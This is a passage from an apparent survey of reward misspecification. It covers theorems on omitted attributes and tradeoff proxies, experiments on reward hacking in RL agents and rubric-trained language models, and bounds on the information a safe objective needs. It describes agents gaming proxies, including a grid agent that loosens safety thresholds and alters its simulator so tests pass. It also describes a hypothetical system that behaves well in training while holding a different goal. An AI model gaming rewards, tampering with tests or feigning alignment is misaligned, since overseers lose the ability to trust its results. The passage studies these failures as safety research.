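Compactness holds in this example, so Theorem 2 applies, but the theorem guarantees harm only if y's lower bound is low enough. At (2, 2), the lower bound of zero prevents harm. The table shows how the outcome changes if y can fall further.

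| Lower bound on y | Final state | Final true utility | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | (4.29, −1) | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

Almost all the additional loss comes from the fall in y. The system gives up ten units of y to gain less than a tenth of a unit of x, because its objective rewards even a tiny improvement in x and omits y. The harm an omission can do therefore depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. The variety of a news feed can't fall below zero, but if the omitted attribute is freedom from suffering, the lower bound may be very low.

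Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can't fall below some level m, then even states with extremely negative attributes have a utility of at least m. The set of allowed states with utility of at least m is therefore unbounded, so it isn't compact. This is a serious restriction, because omissions can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth adds that utilities without limits cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty, which is a further reason not to require them.

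For example, Neth replaces x + y with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. People rank all the states as before and the system behaves the same way, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

### Neth's replacement conditions

Neth proposes two other conditions, neither of which restricts what happens at infinity. **Minimal Balance** requires that, in every possible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, a system that maximizes the proxy drives all unmentioned attributes to their minimum, so it can't reach any such state. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where the best settlement would probably give something to at least one person left out of the negotiation.

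This isn't always true. Suppose the objective omits x, and increasing x requires giving up so much else that the best possible state has x at its lower bound. Neth constructs such a case, with true utility x + 2y and the constraint 2^(x+3) + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The case satisfies compactness but not Minimal Balance, and leaving x out of the objective doesn't reduce the true utility achieved.

People who start at (2, 2) miss the best state but still gain. **Actual Balance** compares the outcome with the starting point instead of the best state. It requires that some attribute the proxy doesn't mention is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than today. If so, optimizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they were. In the main example, (2, 2) doesn't satisfy Actual Balance, but (3, 3) does, because the best state with y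 = 0 has a true utility of only 4.25.

Neth illustrates the condition with a university department that rewards the number of papers it publishes. Publishing more papers might be worth some loss of significance per paper. But if the papers have no significance, publishing more of them can't make up for that, and the department would have been better off without the metric.

This argument depends mostly on Actual Balance, the condition that any world without the omitted attribute is worse than today's. Since Theorem 1 shows that the attribute will disappear, little remains to prove once the condition is granted. The condition is easy to believe about consciousness, but less obvious for an attribute that people would give up in exchange for large gains elsewhere. It is also more likely to fail if the world is already in a bad state.

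Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the regret at the proxy's maximum, and *actual proxy loss* as the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. In the main example, ideal proxy loss is about 2.40 from either starting point. Actual proxy loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Finding out and optimizing the true utility function would be worthwhile if the effort used up less than 2.40 units of utility.

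Neither condition determines the size of the loss. Actual Balance depends only on how people rank the states, so it holds for the sigmoid version of the example whenever it holds for the original. But from (3, 3), the score in the sigmoid version falls only from 0.998 to 0.986, on a scale where the best possible state scores 0.999. People could lose a little or nearly everything from an omission, depending on how much they care about the differences between states, which the ranking alone doesn't show. The results also describe where the system ends up, not how soon it gets there. Events outside its control might stop it from ever reaching the extreme state, though Neth thinks it would be unwise to count on that.

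### Objectives that include everything but trade it off wrongly

A designer can also simplify an objective without leaving any attributes out. For example, a designer who doesn't know the right weights might just add the attributes up. Cross and colleagues study such proxies, which they call *tradeoff proxies*. A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute that people care about, but may trade one off against another at the wrong rate.

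The result concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the attributes are bounded, there is a tradeoff proxy that leads every optimizer to a true utility of η or below if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or below. So for any state on the frontier, including the one people like least, there is a proxy that includes every attribute they care about and still leads to that state.

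The harder part of the proof is constructing such a proxy. For any point on the frontier, no other possible state is at least as good on every attribute, so one can draw a surface of equal proxy scores that touches the set of possible states only at that point. The surface may have to bend sharply to avoid the other possible states, but some proxy that rises with every attribute will always have such a surface. The converse is simpler, because any proxy that rises with every attribute has its maximum on the frontier. If every state on the frontier is acceptable, maximizing such a proxy can't do much harm.

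Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. The objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave fewer meals to serve. For some tradeoff proxy, the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though satisfaction is part of the objective and the system has accurate data about it.

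The size of the loss depends on the shape of the frontier and on how the two goods combine. The table shows some simple versions of the restaurant example, where q is satisfaction and m is the number of meals in some convenient unit. The first pair of functions follows an example from Cross and colleagues, and the frontiers and other functions are additional illustrations.

| Frontier | True utility | Proxy | Chosen plan (q, m) | True utility achieved | Share of the best possible |
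|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved: q² + m² = 100 | 2q + m | q + 2m | (4.5, 8.9) | 17.9 | 80% |
| Straight: q + m = 10 | 2q + m | q + 2m | (0, 10) | 10 | 50% |
| Straight: q + m = 10 | 1.01q + m | q + 1.01m | (0, 10) | 10 | 99% |
| Straight: q + m = 10 | q × m | q + 1.01m | (0, 10) | 0 | 0% |

With a straight frontier, even a tiny error in the weights can move the system from one end to the other. If true utility is a weighted sum, this loses hardly any utility, because people are almost indifferent between the two ends. The disaster in the last row comes from adding up two goods that are valuable only in combination, which is again the disagreement between the product and sum views of value. (The theorem doesn't quite cover this case, because a product stops rising with one factor when the other is zero, but plans very close to the corner are almost as bad.) An objective can include every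 good and still ruin the outcome if it treats them as substitutes when they aren't.

Cross and colleagues also ask when a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state. This requires a state on the Pareto frontier that does not dominate any other possible state, where dominating means being at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. They consider this possible but "not terribly natural". The restaurant wouldn't qualify, because serving a thousand joyless meals is still better than serving five hundred. Like their other theorems, this is only an existence result.

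### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective can also give weight to something that people value only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple world in which an agent can visit a terminal goal, which is what people want, or stay at an instrumental goal, which helps it get there. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, but after each visit the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward matches the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where the proxy gives M/20.

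Suppose M is 100 and each visit to the terminal goal takes about 1,000 steps, including the wait. An agent that keeps returning to the terminal goal averages roughly 0.1 reward per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 5 per step according to the proxy. A system that maximizes average proxy reward will therefore stay at the instrumental goal and never reach the terminal goal.

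This is consistent with the result that optimizing a proxy within ε of true utility everywhere loses at most 2ε of true utility, because that result concerns errors in the value of whole outcomes, and the error here is in the reward for a single step. An error of 5 is small next to a reward of 100, but it is about 50 times the average reward per step that the best policy could earn. When a system can collect a mistaken reward repeatedly, the total should be compared with what the system could earn over the same period.

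### Early experiments with nine flawed rewards

In the theory, every incomplete proxy that meets the conditions eventually does harm. Experiments can show how often flawed objectives do harm in practice, and whether more capable systems do more of it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made an early attempt in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote a true reward for each of four simulators, trained agents with fairly small neural networks on nine flawed substitutes, and measured how the agents did on the true reward.

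*The Effects of Reward Misspecification: Mapping and Mitigating Misaligned Models* sorts flaws in proxy objectives into three kinds. A proxy with *misweighting* includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with the *wrong ontology* uses different considerations to capture the same idea, such as the average speed of cars instead of the average commute time. A proxy with the *wrong scope* measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

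| Simulator | Kind of error | What the proxy did | Did true reward drop? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalized acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalized lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong ontology | Rewarded speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong scope | Measured speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
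| COVID policy | Misweighting | Gave too little weight to health | No | No |
| COVID policy | Wrong ontology | Ignored political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Misweighting | Gave too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Wrong ontology | Penalized shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Wrong ontology | Rewarded low health risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, but only one of the four misweightings did. This fits the restaurant example, where the wrong weights can do a lot of harm or almost none. The Atari misweighting counts as harmless in this tally, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, true reward rose at first and then fell.

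In the best-known case, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call such changes *phase transitions* and argue that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller networks.

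The COVID proxy that ignored political cost is the closest match to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because it left out one attribute. Larger networks imposed social distancing earlier, before there were obvious signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but incurred the political cost that the proxy ignored.

In the glucose case, whether the result counts as a failure depends on the choice of true reward. Larger networks gave a simulated diabetic more insulin and reduced the risk of a dangerous episode. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money, and the additional insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might welcome the same result.

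In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated across the agents' runs, even when optimizing the proxy did harm. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed had a negative correlation. A developer who checked the correlation before deployment would have approved several of the harmful proxies. But Pan and colleagues designed all nine errors by hand, so the proportion that did harm doesn't show how often real objectives would be harmful.

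### Whether capability still makes it worse

Later tests with language models have partly confirmed the connection between capability and harm. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles in which the agent observes one reward while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. Language models often scored well on the observed reward and poorly on the hidden one before any additional training. Training on the observed reward widened the gap in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

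Some evidence also supports sudden shifts. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes one environment in which models exploited the evaluator only above a certain size. When researchers probed the same models directly, they found measurable signs that the models could predict what the evaluator would accept. A threshold in one environment is modest evidence, but it resembles what Pan and colleagues saw in much smaller networks.

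*SpecBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that write software, provides evidence to the contrary. It let the systems see one set of tests while they worked, then scored the finished programs on a hidden set. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did much better on the hidden ones, apparently because they were better at working out what the program was supposed to do. Even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

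These findings are compatible because "more capable" means different things in them. Pan and colleagues gave larger networks the same flawed reward and let them optimize it from scratch. The models in *SpecBench* differ in their whole training history, and the stronger ones are stronger partly because they better understand what people usually mean. That understanding can make up for an incomplete objective, at least when a good programmer would infer the missing part, whereas optimizing the incomplete objective harder does not.

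### Checklists for medical advice

The most direct recent tests of omission and wrong tradeoffs use *rubrics*, which are checklists that developers write for questions with no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice. A language-model judge checks an answer against each item, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the items it satisfies. The items are much like the attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

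Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and separated two sources of error. The judge might credit items that the answer doesn't satisfy, or the rubric might omit something important. To measure the judge's mistakes, they had three stronger models check each item for which a trained model had newly gained credit. When a weak judge graded answers to medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. The increase was similar when they trained models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

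But a better judge didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators who judged the answers without a rubric preferred the original one. The answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Theorem 1 would lead us to expect this decline if relevance and completeness compete for space in an answer, although here the unmentioned qualities did not fall to their minimum. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about the cause as correlational.

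*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the problem comes from adding up the scores for individual rubric items. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written and that weren't used in training, such as whether the answer clearly stated an emergency referral. The model's answers also became four times as long, and in one of them the instruction to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

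The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers. Adding the name of a specific medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore omit crucial advice and still increase its reward by adding a trivial detail.

They then kept the wording of the rubric items but changed how the reward combined them, so that items in the same group counted only if the answer satisfied all of them. Suppose a group has three items of equal weight, and the model satisfies each of the two easy ones 90% of the time and the crucial one 20% of the time. If the reward sums the items, a one-percentage-point improvement on any of them raises the expected reward by the same amount. Under the grouped reward, if the items are independent, a one-point improvement on the crucial item raises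 the expected reward by 0.9 × 0.9 × 1% = 0.81% of the group's weight, while the same improvement on an easy item raises it by only 0.9 × 0.2 × 1% = 0.18%.

This regrouping recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length alone didn't cause the loss. The result is good evidence that the way an objective combines considerations can do harm, as in the last row of the restaurant table. Some of the remaining loss may come from things the rubrics never mentioned, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggested. Language models did the scoring in both studies, although *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used criteria from physicians.

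The harm also depended on the subject. When two judges from different model families compared medical answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model, one in about 66% of pairs and the other in about 94%. They disagreed about science. For creative and other writing, both preferred the trained model almost every time, even though it was trained on the same kind of weighted-sum reward. Perhaps strengths elsewhere can make up for one weak element in a story but not in medical advice.

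## How much information a safe objective needs

Developers can usually repair an objective once they know what is wrong with it. If a medical rubric rewards completeness but not brevity, they can add an item for brevity. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy accept this, but argue that a very capable system could go wrong in more ways than anyone can list in advance. They prove a lower bound on the information about human preferences that an objective must contain before such a system can pursue it safely.

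In one example, an AI agent writes software for an energy grid and gets credit for reducing the number of outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so the outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. It also modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the simulation tests. The developers could rule out both changes, but they would have to think of them first.

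### The model and its two baselines

The designer has a true reward function r\*, which scores every possible *outcome*. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole record of its future observations, including the requests it receives, the data it reads and the logs of its software in use. The designer conveys a limited number of bits about r\*, and these determine a proxy r̂. The agent knows how its environment responds to every course of action and picks the one with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer has to settle on the proxy before knowing which outcomes the agent can bring about.

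Marklund and colleagues call the result catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines:

- **Contemporary value** (V₀) is the expected true reward of the best course of action that someone could choose without any information about the true reward or the environment.
- **Primordial value** (V̄) is the expected true reward when a capable agent maximizes an objective that contains no information about the true reward.

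An agent that writes code roughly at random will probably leave the grid as the engineers built it, so contemporary value may be fairly high. A capable agent with an unrelated goal might take the grid apart to achieve that goal. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where primordial value is close to zero and the threshold is far above it.

### The bound

Their Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that avoids catastrophe in this sense. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. The proxy must then satisfy

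I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / highest expected attainability) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

The left side is the *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy contains about what the designer wants. A fixed-length message from the designer must be at least this long. Letting the length vary can make the average slightly shorter, but by at most about 23 bits when the requirement is 2.3 million bits.

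The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about. The theorem averages attainability over all the environments the designer considers possible and uses the outcome with the highest average. If that average is one in a million, the first factor is a million. This factor is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must identify to be reasonably sure that the agent can reach one of them.

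The second factor is roughly the cost of identifying one safe outcome. Bern(p) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the *KL divergence* between two such coins is

KL(Bern(a) ‖ Bern(b)) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

It measures the information needed to raise a success rate from b to a. In the theorem, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that an unrelated objective produces. The proof uses the average reward with negative rewards counted as zero, which is at most V̄ + σ̄/2.

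### Why the two factors multiply

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, independently of the others. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. The agent can attain the outcomes in just one group, and the designer doesn't know which group.

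The agent will find out which group is attainable and choose the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. The designer therefore has to make sure the top-scoring outcome is safe in most of the groups. If only one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes about log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. With a threshold of 0.5, the designer can be wrong about half the groups, which reduces the average to 2.3 bits per group. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so a million groups require 2.3 million bits in total.

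Nearly all of this information turns out to be unnecessary, because the agent uses only one group. The designer still has to supply all of it, because they don't know in advance which group the agent will use.

The toy case also assumes that a randomly chosen course of action is much more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen outcome. If a random course of action has a 90% chance of being safe, an agent that acts at random does well 90% of the time with no information, while a competent agent with an unrelated objective does badly 99% of the time. The explanation for this gap has to come from outside the model, from facts about the world such as that people have spent a long time arranging it to suit themselves and that clumsy behaviour rarely undoes their work.

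### How many bits that is in practice

Suppose the threshold V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, so the second factor is again 2.3 bits. The table gives the number of bits required at different levels of attainability. The last column shows how long 40 labelers, the size of the InstructGPT team, would take to supply those bits if each made one perfect comparison every second without a break.

| Highest expected attainability | Bits needed | Size as a file | Time for 40 labelers |
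|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 233 | 29 bytes | 6 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 0.3 megabytes | 16 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion | 0.3 gigabytes | 1.8 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1,800 years |

These times are too short, because a comparison between two answers carries at most one bit and usually less. If labelers pick the better answer 84% of the time, the rate the InstructGPT agreement figure implied, each comparison carries at most 0.37 bits. The designer would then need more than 6 million comparisons to get 2.3 million bits. Comparisons from the same ranking also carry overlapping information. The 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine answers carry at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits in total, because there are only 9! possible rankings.

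The proxy also has to store the information. A reward model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 112 billion bits. That would be more than enough for an attainability of one in a billion, but one in a trillion would take about 146 billion parameters.

Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends mostly on attainability and much less on how rare safe outcomes are, unless they are extraordinarily rare. If V̄ + σ̄/2 fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, the second factor would rise only from 2.3 to 9.0 bits.

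Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. But a terabyte is the length of a full description of one record of the future, and the designer only needs to pick out some record that is safe. If one record in a hundred were safe, seven bits would be enough. The terabyte figure is reasonable only if nearly every possible record is unsafe, perhaps because most long strings of symbols are gibberish. Even then, "the grid works and nobody has tampered with it" is much shorter than a list of all the records in which that is true. The theorem rules out such descriptions by assuming that the rewards are independent.

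### Rewards that resemble one another

Under independence, knowing how bad a blackout would be on Monday doesn't help predict how bad one would be on Tuesday. This is implausible, and Marklund and colleagues call it a limitation. Their Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into *cells*. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The designer and the agent both know which outcomes belong to which cell. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of a cell, which is the highest probability with which a capable agent can bring about any of the outcomes in it.

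This could reduce the requirement to almost nothing, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that it would in the coding example. They consider an environment where each course of action leads to one definite outcome, and argue that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme version of this assumption, the agent can attain either every outcome in a cell or none. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound does not change.

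At the opposite extreme, whether one outcome in a cell is attainable is independent of whether the others are. The table compares the two assumptions when a single outcome has an attainability of one in a million and the second factor is 2.3 bits.

| Outcomes in each cell | Bits needed if a cell is all or nothing | Bits needed if outcomes are independently attainable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
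| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 3.7 |

For broad cells, the last column seems closer to the truth. Two logs that differ only in the temperature at a substation one afternoon are equally good. Because the agent can't control the weather, it can hardly ever produce one particular log, but it can nearly always produce some log in which the grid works. If the designer and the agent both know that these logs are equally good, the designer needs to tell the agent very little.

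The argument that a safe objective needs a lot of information is stronger if the cells are narrow. A log from a grid with loosened thresholds may look much like a log from a safe one until the day of the blackout, so a proxy that treats similar-looking logs alike will make the mistake the designer fears. Real objectives presumably fall between these cases, so the number of bits depends on how well the proxy generalizes from familiar outcomes to the ones a capable agent would choose. Theorem 2 covers only the case where the proxy generalizes perfectly within cells and not at all between them.

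The other condition, that true reward is independent of what the agent can attain, is also doubtful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives several reasons why the state of the world contains information about what people want. People have changed the world to suit their preferences, and evolution has fitted those preferences to the world. For example, we want oxygen and live on a planet that has it. If attainable outcomes tend to be good for these reasons, a proxy could be safe with fewer bits than the theorem requires. But an agent powerful enough to change the atmosphere can attain many outcomes that evolution did not prepare us for.

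### A new definition of catastrophe

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues propose two new reference values. *Baseline value* (V^∅) is the expected true reward over time if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* (V^⊥) is the expected true reward when the world's history is independent of what people want and follows the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. A very simple distribution could make every state of the world equally likely at every moment, or keep the world in a single, easily described state forever.

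An agent's expected performance V is then *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ η·V^⊥ + (1 − η)·V^∅.

Here η, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the gap between the two values that the agent destroys. A robot that knocks over a vase achieves less than the baseline value but destroys only a tiny part of the gap. Cross and colleagues' similar definition uses a fixed level of human value as its threshold instead of a fraction of a gap.

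The paper includes a small example that can be calculated exactly. The world's state is a position on a 48 by 48 grid, with one location that people want to be near and another that they want to avoid. Without an agent, people gradually move towards the good location. With the paper's settings, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so performance is 0.5-catastrophic at 3.9 or below. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from later progress. An agent that froze the world in its starting position would therefore lose 47% of the gap between baseline and orthogonal value.

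Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft to show that their definition of catastrophe fits the ordinary meaning of the word, since nobody would call a bad position on a grid a catastrophe. They imagine a player who has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion blocks, with 440 types of block. The program for a completely random arrangement of blocks needs only 12 symbols beyond the standard opening and closing code. Such an arrangement would almost certainly contain no city, so orthogonal value represents the loss of everything the player has built. It would also almost certainly contain none of the buildings the player detests, such as giant spiders for someone with a phobia, so it is far better than what a malicious agent would produce. The argument is informal and depends on using an ordinary programming language, because someone could invent a language in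 which the player's ideal city had the shortest description.

In an early version of the other paper, Marklund and colleagues defined catastrophe using the value that results when an agent competently pursues an unrelated goal. They say they dropped this definition because it depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. An agent with an unrelated goal might demolish the city or ignore it, and we would need to know which before we could say what counts as a catastrophe. With the new definition, researchers can decide what counts as a catastrophe before asking whether misspecified agents cause one.

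The main text of the new paper contains no bound on bits, but the change makes little difference to Theorem 1 under that theorem's assumptions. If the rewards of all outcomes come from the same distribution, any outcome chosen without information about the true reward has the same expected value, whether an agent or a random process chooses it, so primordial value equals orthogonal value. In the toy case, if baseline value is 0.9 and orthogonal value is 0.01, performance at or below 0.455 is 0.5-catastrophic, and staying at or above that level requires at least 2.0 bits per group instead of 2.3. If rewards aren't independent, the two values can differ, and the bound would need a new proof.

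### What language models already know

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people want and why. This text might supply far more information about human values than labelers could. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had made part of the problem easier than researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had claimed. OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to follow human directions and act within moral constraints pretty well.

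Barnett says that these researchers never expected AI systems to be ignorant of human values. The argument concerns what Barnett calls the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that developers can use to find out how good an outcome is. A system that understood human values wouldn't solve this problem if it lied or stayed silent, but GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer when asked. The researchers had often described value identification as hard because human value is complex. If a language model has already learned a good enough function, developers only have to point to it, and the pointer can be short even if the function is complicated.

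The institute's side replies that its argument was about what a system prefers, not its ability to predict human values. It relies on Yudkowsky's point that experience corrects false beliefs but not wrong values. Suppose a system wants only to calculate digits of pi and believes it will get the chance if it behaves well for now. It could earn the same scores in training as a system that wants what its developers want. On this view, developers who can't reliably give a system any particular goal are even less likely to give it a complex one.

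Critics of this reply point out that developers control the training and can penalize bad behaviour as easily as false beliefs. Feedback may also become more detailed as cruder mistakes disappear. A system that has learned never to lie would lose reward when a lie would protect someone from a murderer, so it would learn the exception. This is a good answer to the claim that a system with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. It doesn't help with the system whose goal is digits of pi, which would learn the exception too.

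### Whether that knowledge counts towards the bound

Information in the agent's beliefs doesn't count toward the information a safe objective needs. The agent in Theorem 1 knows its environment perfectly, and the result would be the same if it also knew the true reward perfectly, because only the proxy determines what it does. The institute's distinction therefore holds in the model.

Information from the same text does count if it gets into the proxy. Developers can put it there by using a language model as a judge, as in the rubric experiments, or by building a reward model from a language model. The bound applies to the total bits from all sources, including code, comparisons and books, so comparing 2.3 trillion bits with the output of 40 labelers alone is misleading. Suppose developers train a model on 10 trillion words, and every thousand words add one bit about human values to the proxy.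 This rate is a guess, but it would give the proxy 10 billion bits. That is several times what the proxy needs if attainability is one in a billion, but less than 0.5% of what it needs if attainability is one in a trillion.

The theorem still applies when the designer gives only a short instruction to do what people would consider good. When Marklund and colleagues relate mutual information to the length of the designer's message, they assume that everything the proxy contains about the true reward passes through that message, so the training text would count as part of the message. The number of bits stays the same, but other people have already written most of them down, so the designer's contribution can be small.

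We could instead ask how much information the proxy still lacks once it has the text. That amount should be smaller, but we can't get it from Theorem 1. Someone who had read everything people have written about blackouts would not treat the badness of each new one as an independent draw, so the theorem's main assumption would fail.

It also matters whether the information is about the right outcomes. The bound concerns the attainable outcomes that score highest on the proxy, which may be very unlike anything in the training text. Barnett notes that early discussions of value identification covered this difficulty at length, calling it *edge instantiation*. GPT-4's good answers to everyday moral questions are evidence about everyday outcomes. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak judge's error rate rose during training, while a strong judge's stayed fairly low. This suggests that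 better judges stay more accurate under optimization, though those systems were far less capable than the agent in the theorem.

### Objectives that are not only about outcomes

The theorem covers agents that care only about outcomes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety gained by shaping a system's motivations will come from motivations to reject certain actions, such as seizing power, rather than from the system sharing our long-term goals. These motivations needn't resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets.

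A grid agent that refuses to alter safety thresholds or simulators doesn't need to know the value of every possible future. The model gives this some support, because a suitable course of action can achieve contemporary value with no information about the true reward. Making the unrestricted pursuit of outcomes safe is what requires so many bits. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than contemporary value with very little information. But designers also have to specify any rule about actions, and a capable agent that still aims to reduce outages may find an action that the rule doesn't cover.

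Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. They also acknowledge that developers often stop training early and fix the system's parameters, so it doesn't explicitly maximize an objective once deployed. It might still behave as if it did, and they leave open the conditions under which such a system is safe.

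## Random errors in feedback under strong optimization

Random mistakes in human feedback seem less threatening than a missing value, because they should cancel out as developers collect more data. This is mostly true of the order of people's preferences. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, but labelers click the wrong button a quarter of the time. The data will then show A ahead by 75 to 25. In general, if a fraction p of people prefer A and labelers flip a fraction ε of their choices at random, the share of recorded choices for A is

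ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

As long as ε is below one half, this share is above 50% exactly when p is. But when preferences are almost evenly split, errors increase the number of labels needed to identify the majority. For a 60–40 preference, a developer needs about 65 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing the right majority, and about 270 if labelers flip a quarter of them.

The strength of a preference survives less well. The Bradley–Terry model turns a share p into a score difference of ln(p/(1 − p)), so a quarter of flipped labels has the following effect:

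| People who prefer the better answer | Score difference without flips | Recorded share with flips | Score difference with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |
| 100% | no limit | 75% | 1.10 |

Flipped labels shrink small differences in score by about half and large ones by much more, which distorts tradeoffs. Suppose 99% of people prefer a medical answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction, while 60% prefer one with a slightly tidier layout. If the reward model adds up the scores of such features, it should take 12 improvements as minor as the layout to outweigh the warning. With the flipped labels, it takes only six. Labelers who compared the two complete answers would still rank them correctly, so the distortion matters when the reward model has to infer a comparison that nobody made.

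This example assumes that labelers flip easy comparisons as often as hard ones. If they err mainly on close comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry model describes, noise shrinks every score difference by the same factor and doesn't change the tradeoffs. However, more labels won't average out mistakes that labelers share.

### Picking the best of many options

Even an unbiased score becomes misleading once a system picks the option that scores highest, because that option probably had a lucky error. Let the proxy be U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 options by proxy score will score about 4.6 on average, but its true utility will be only about 2.3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule, which for averages of zero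 is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

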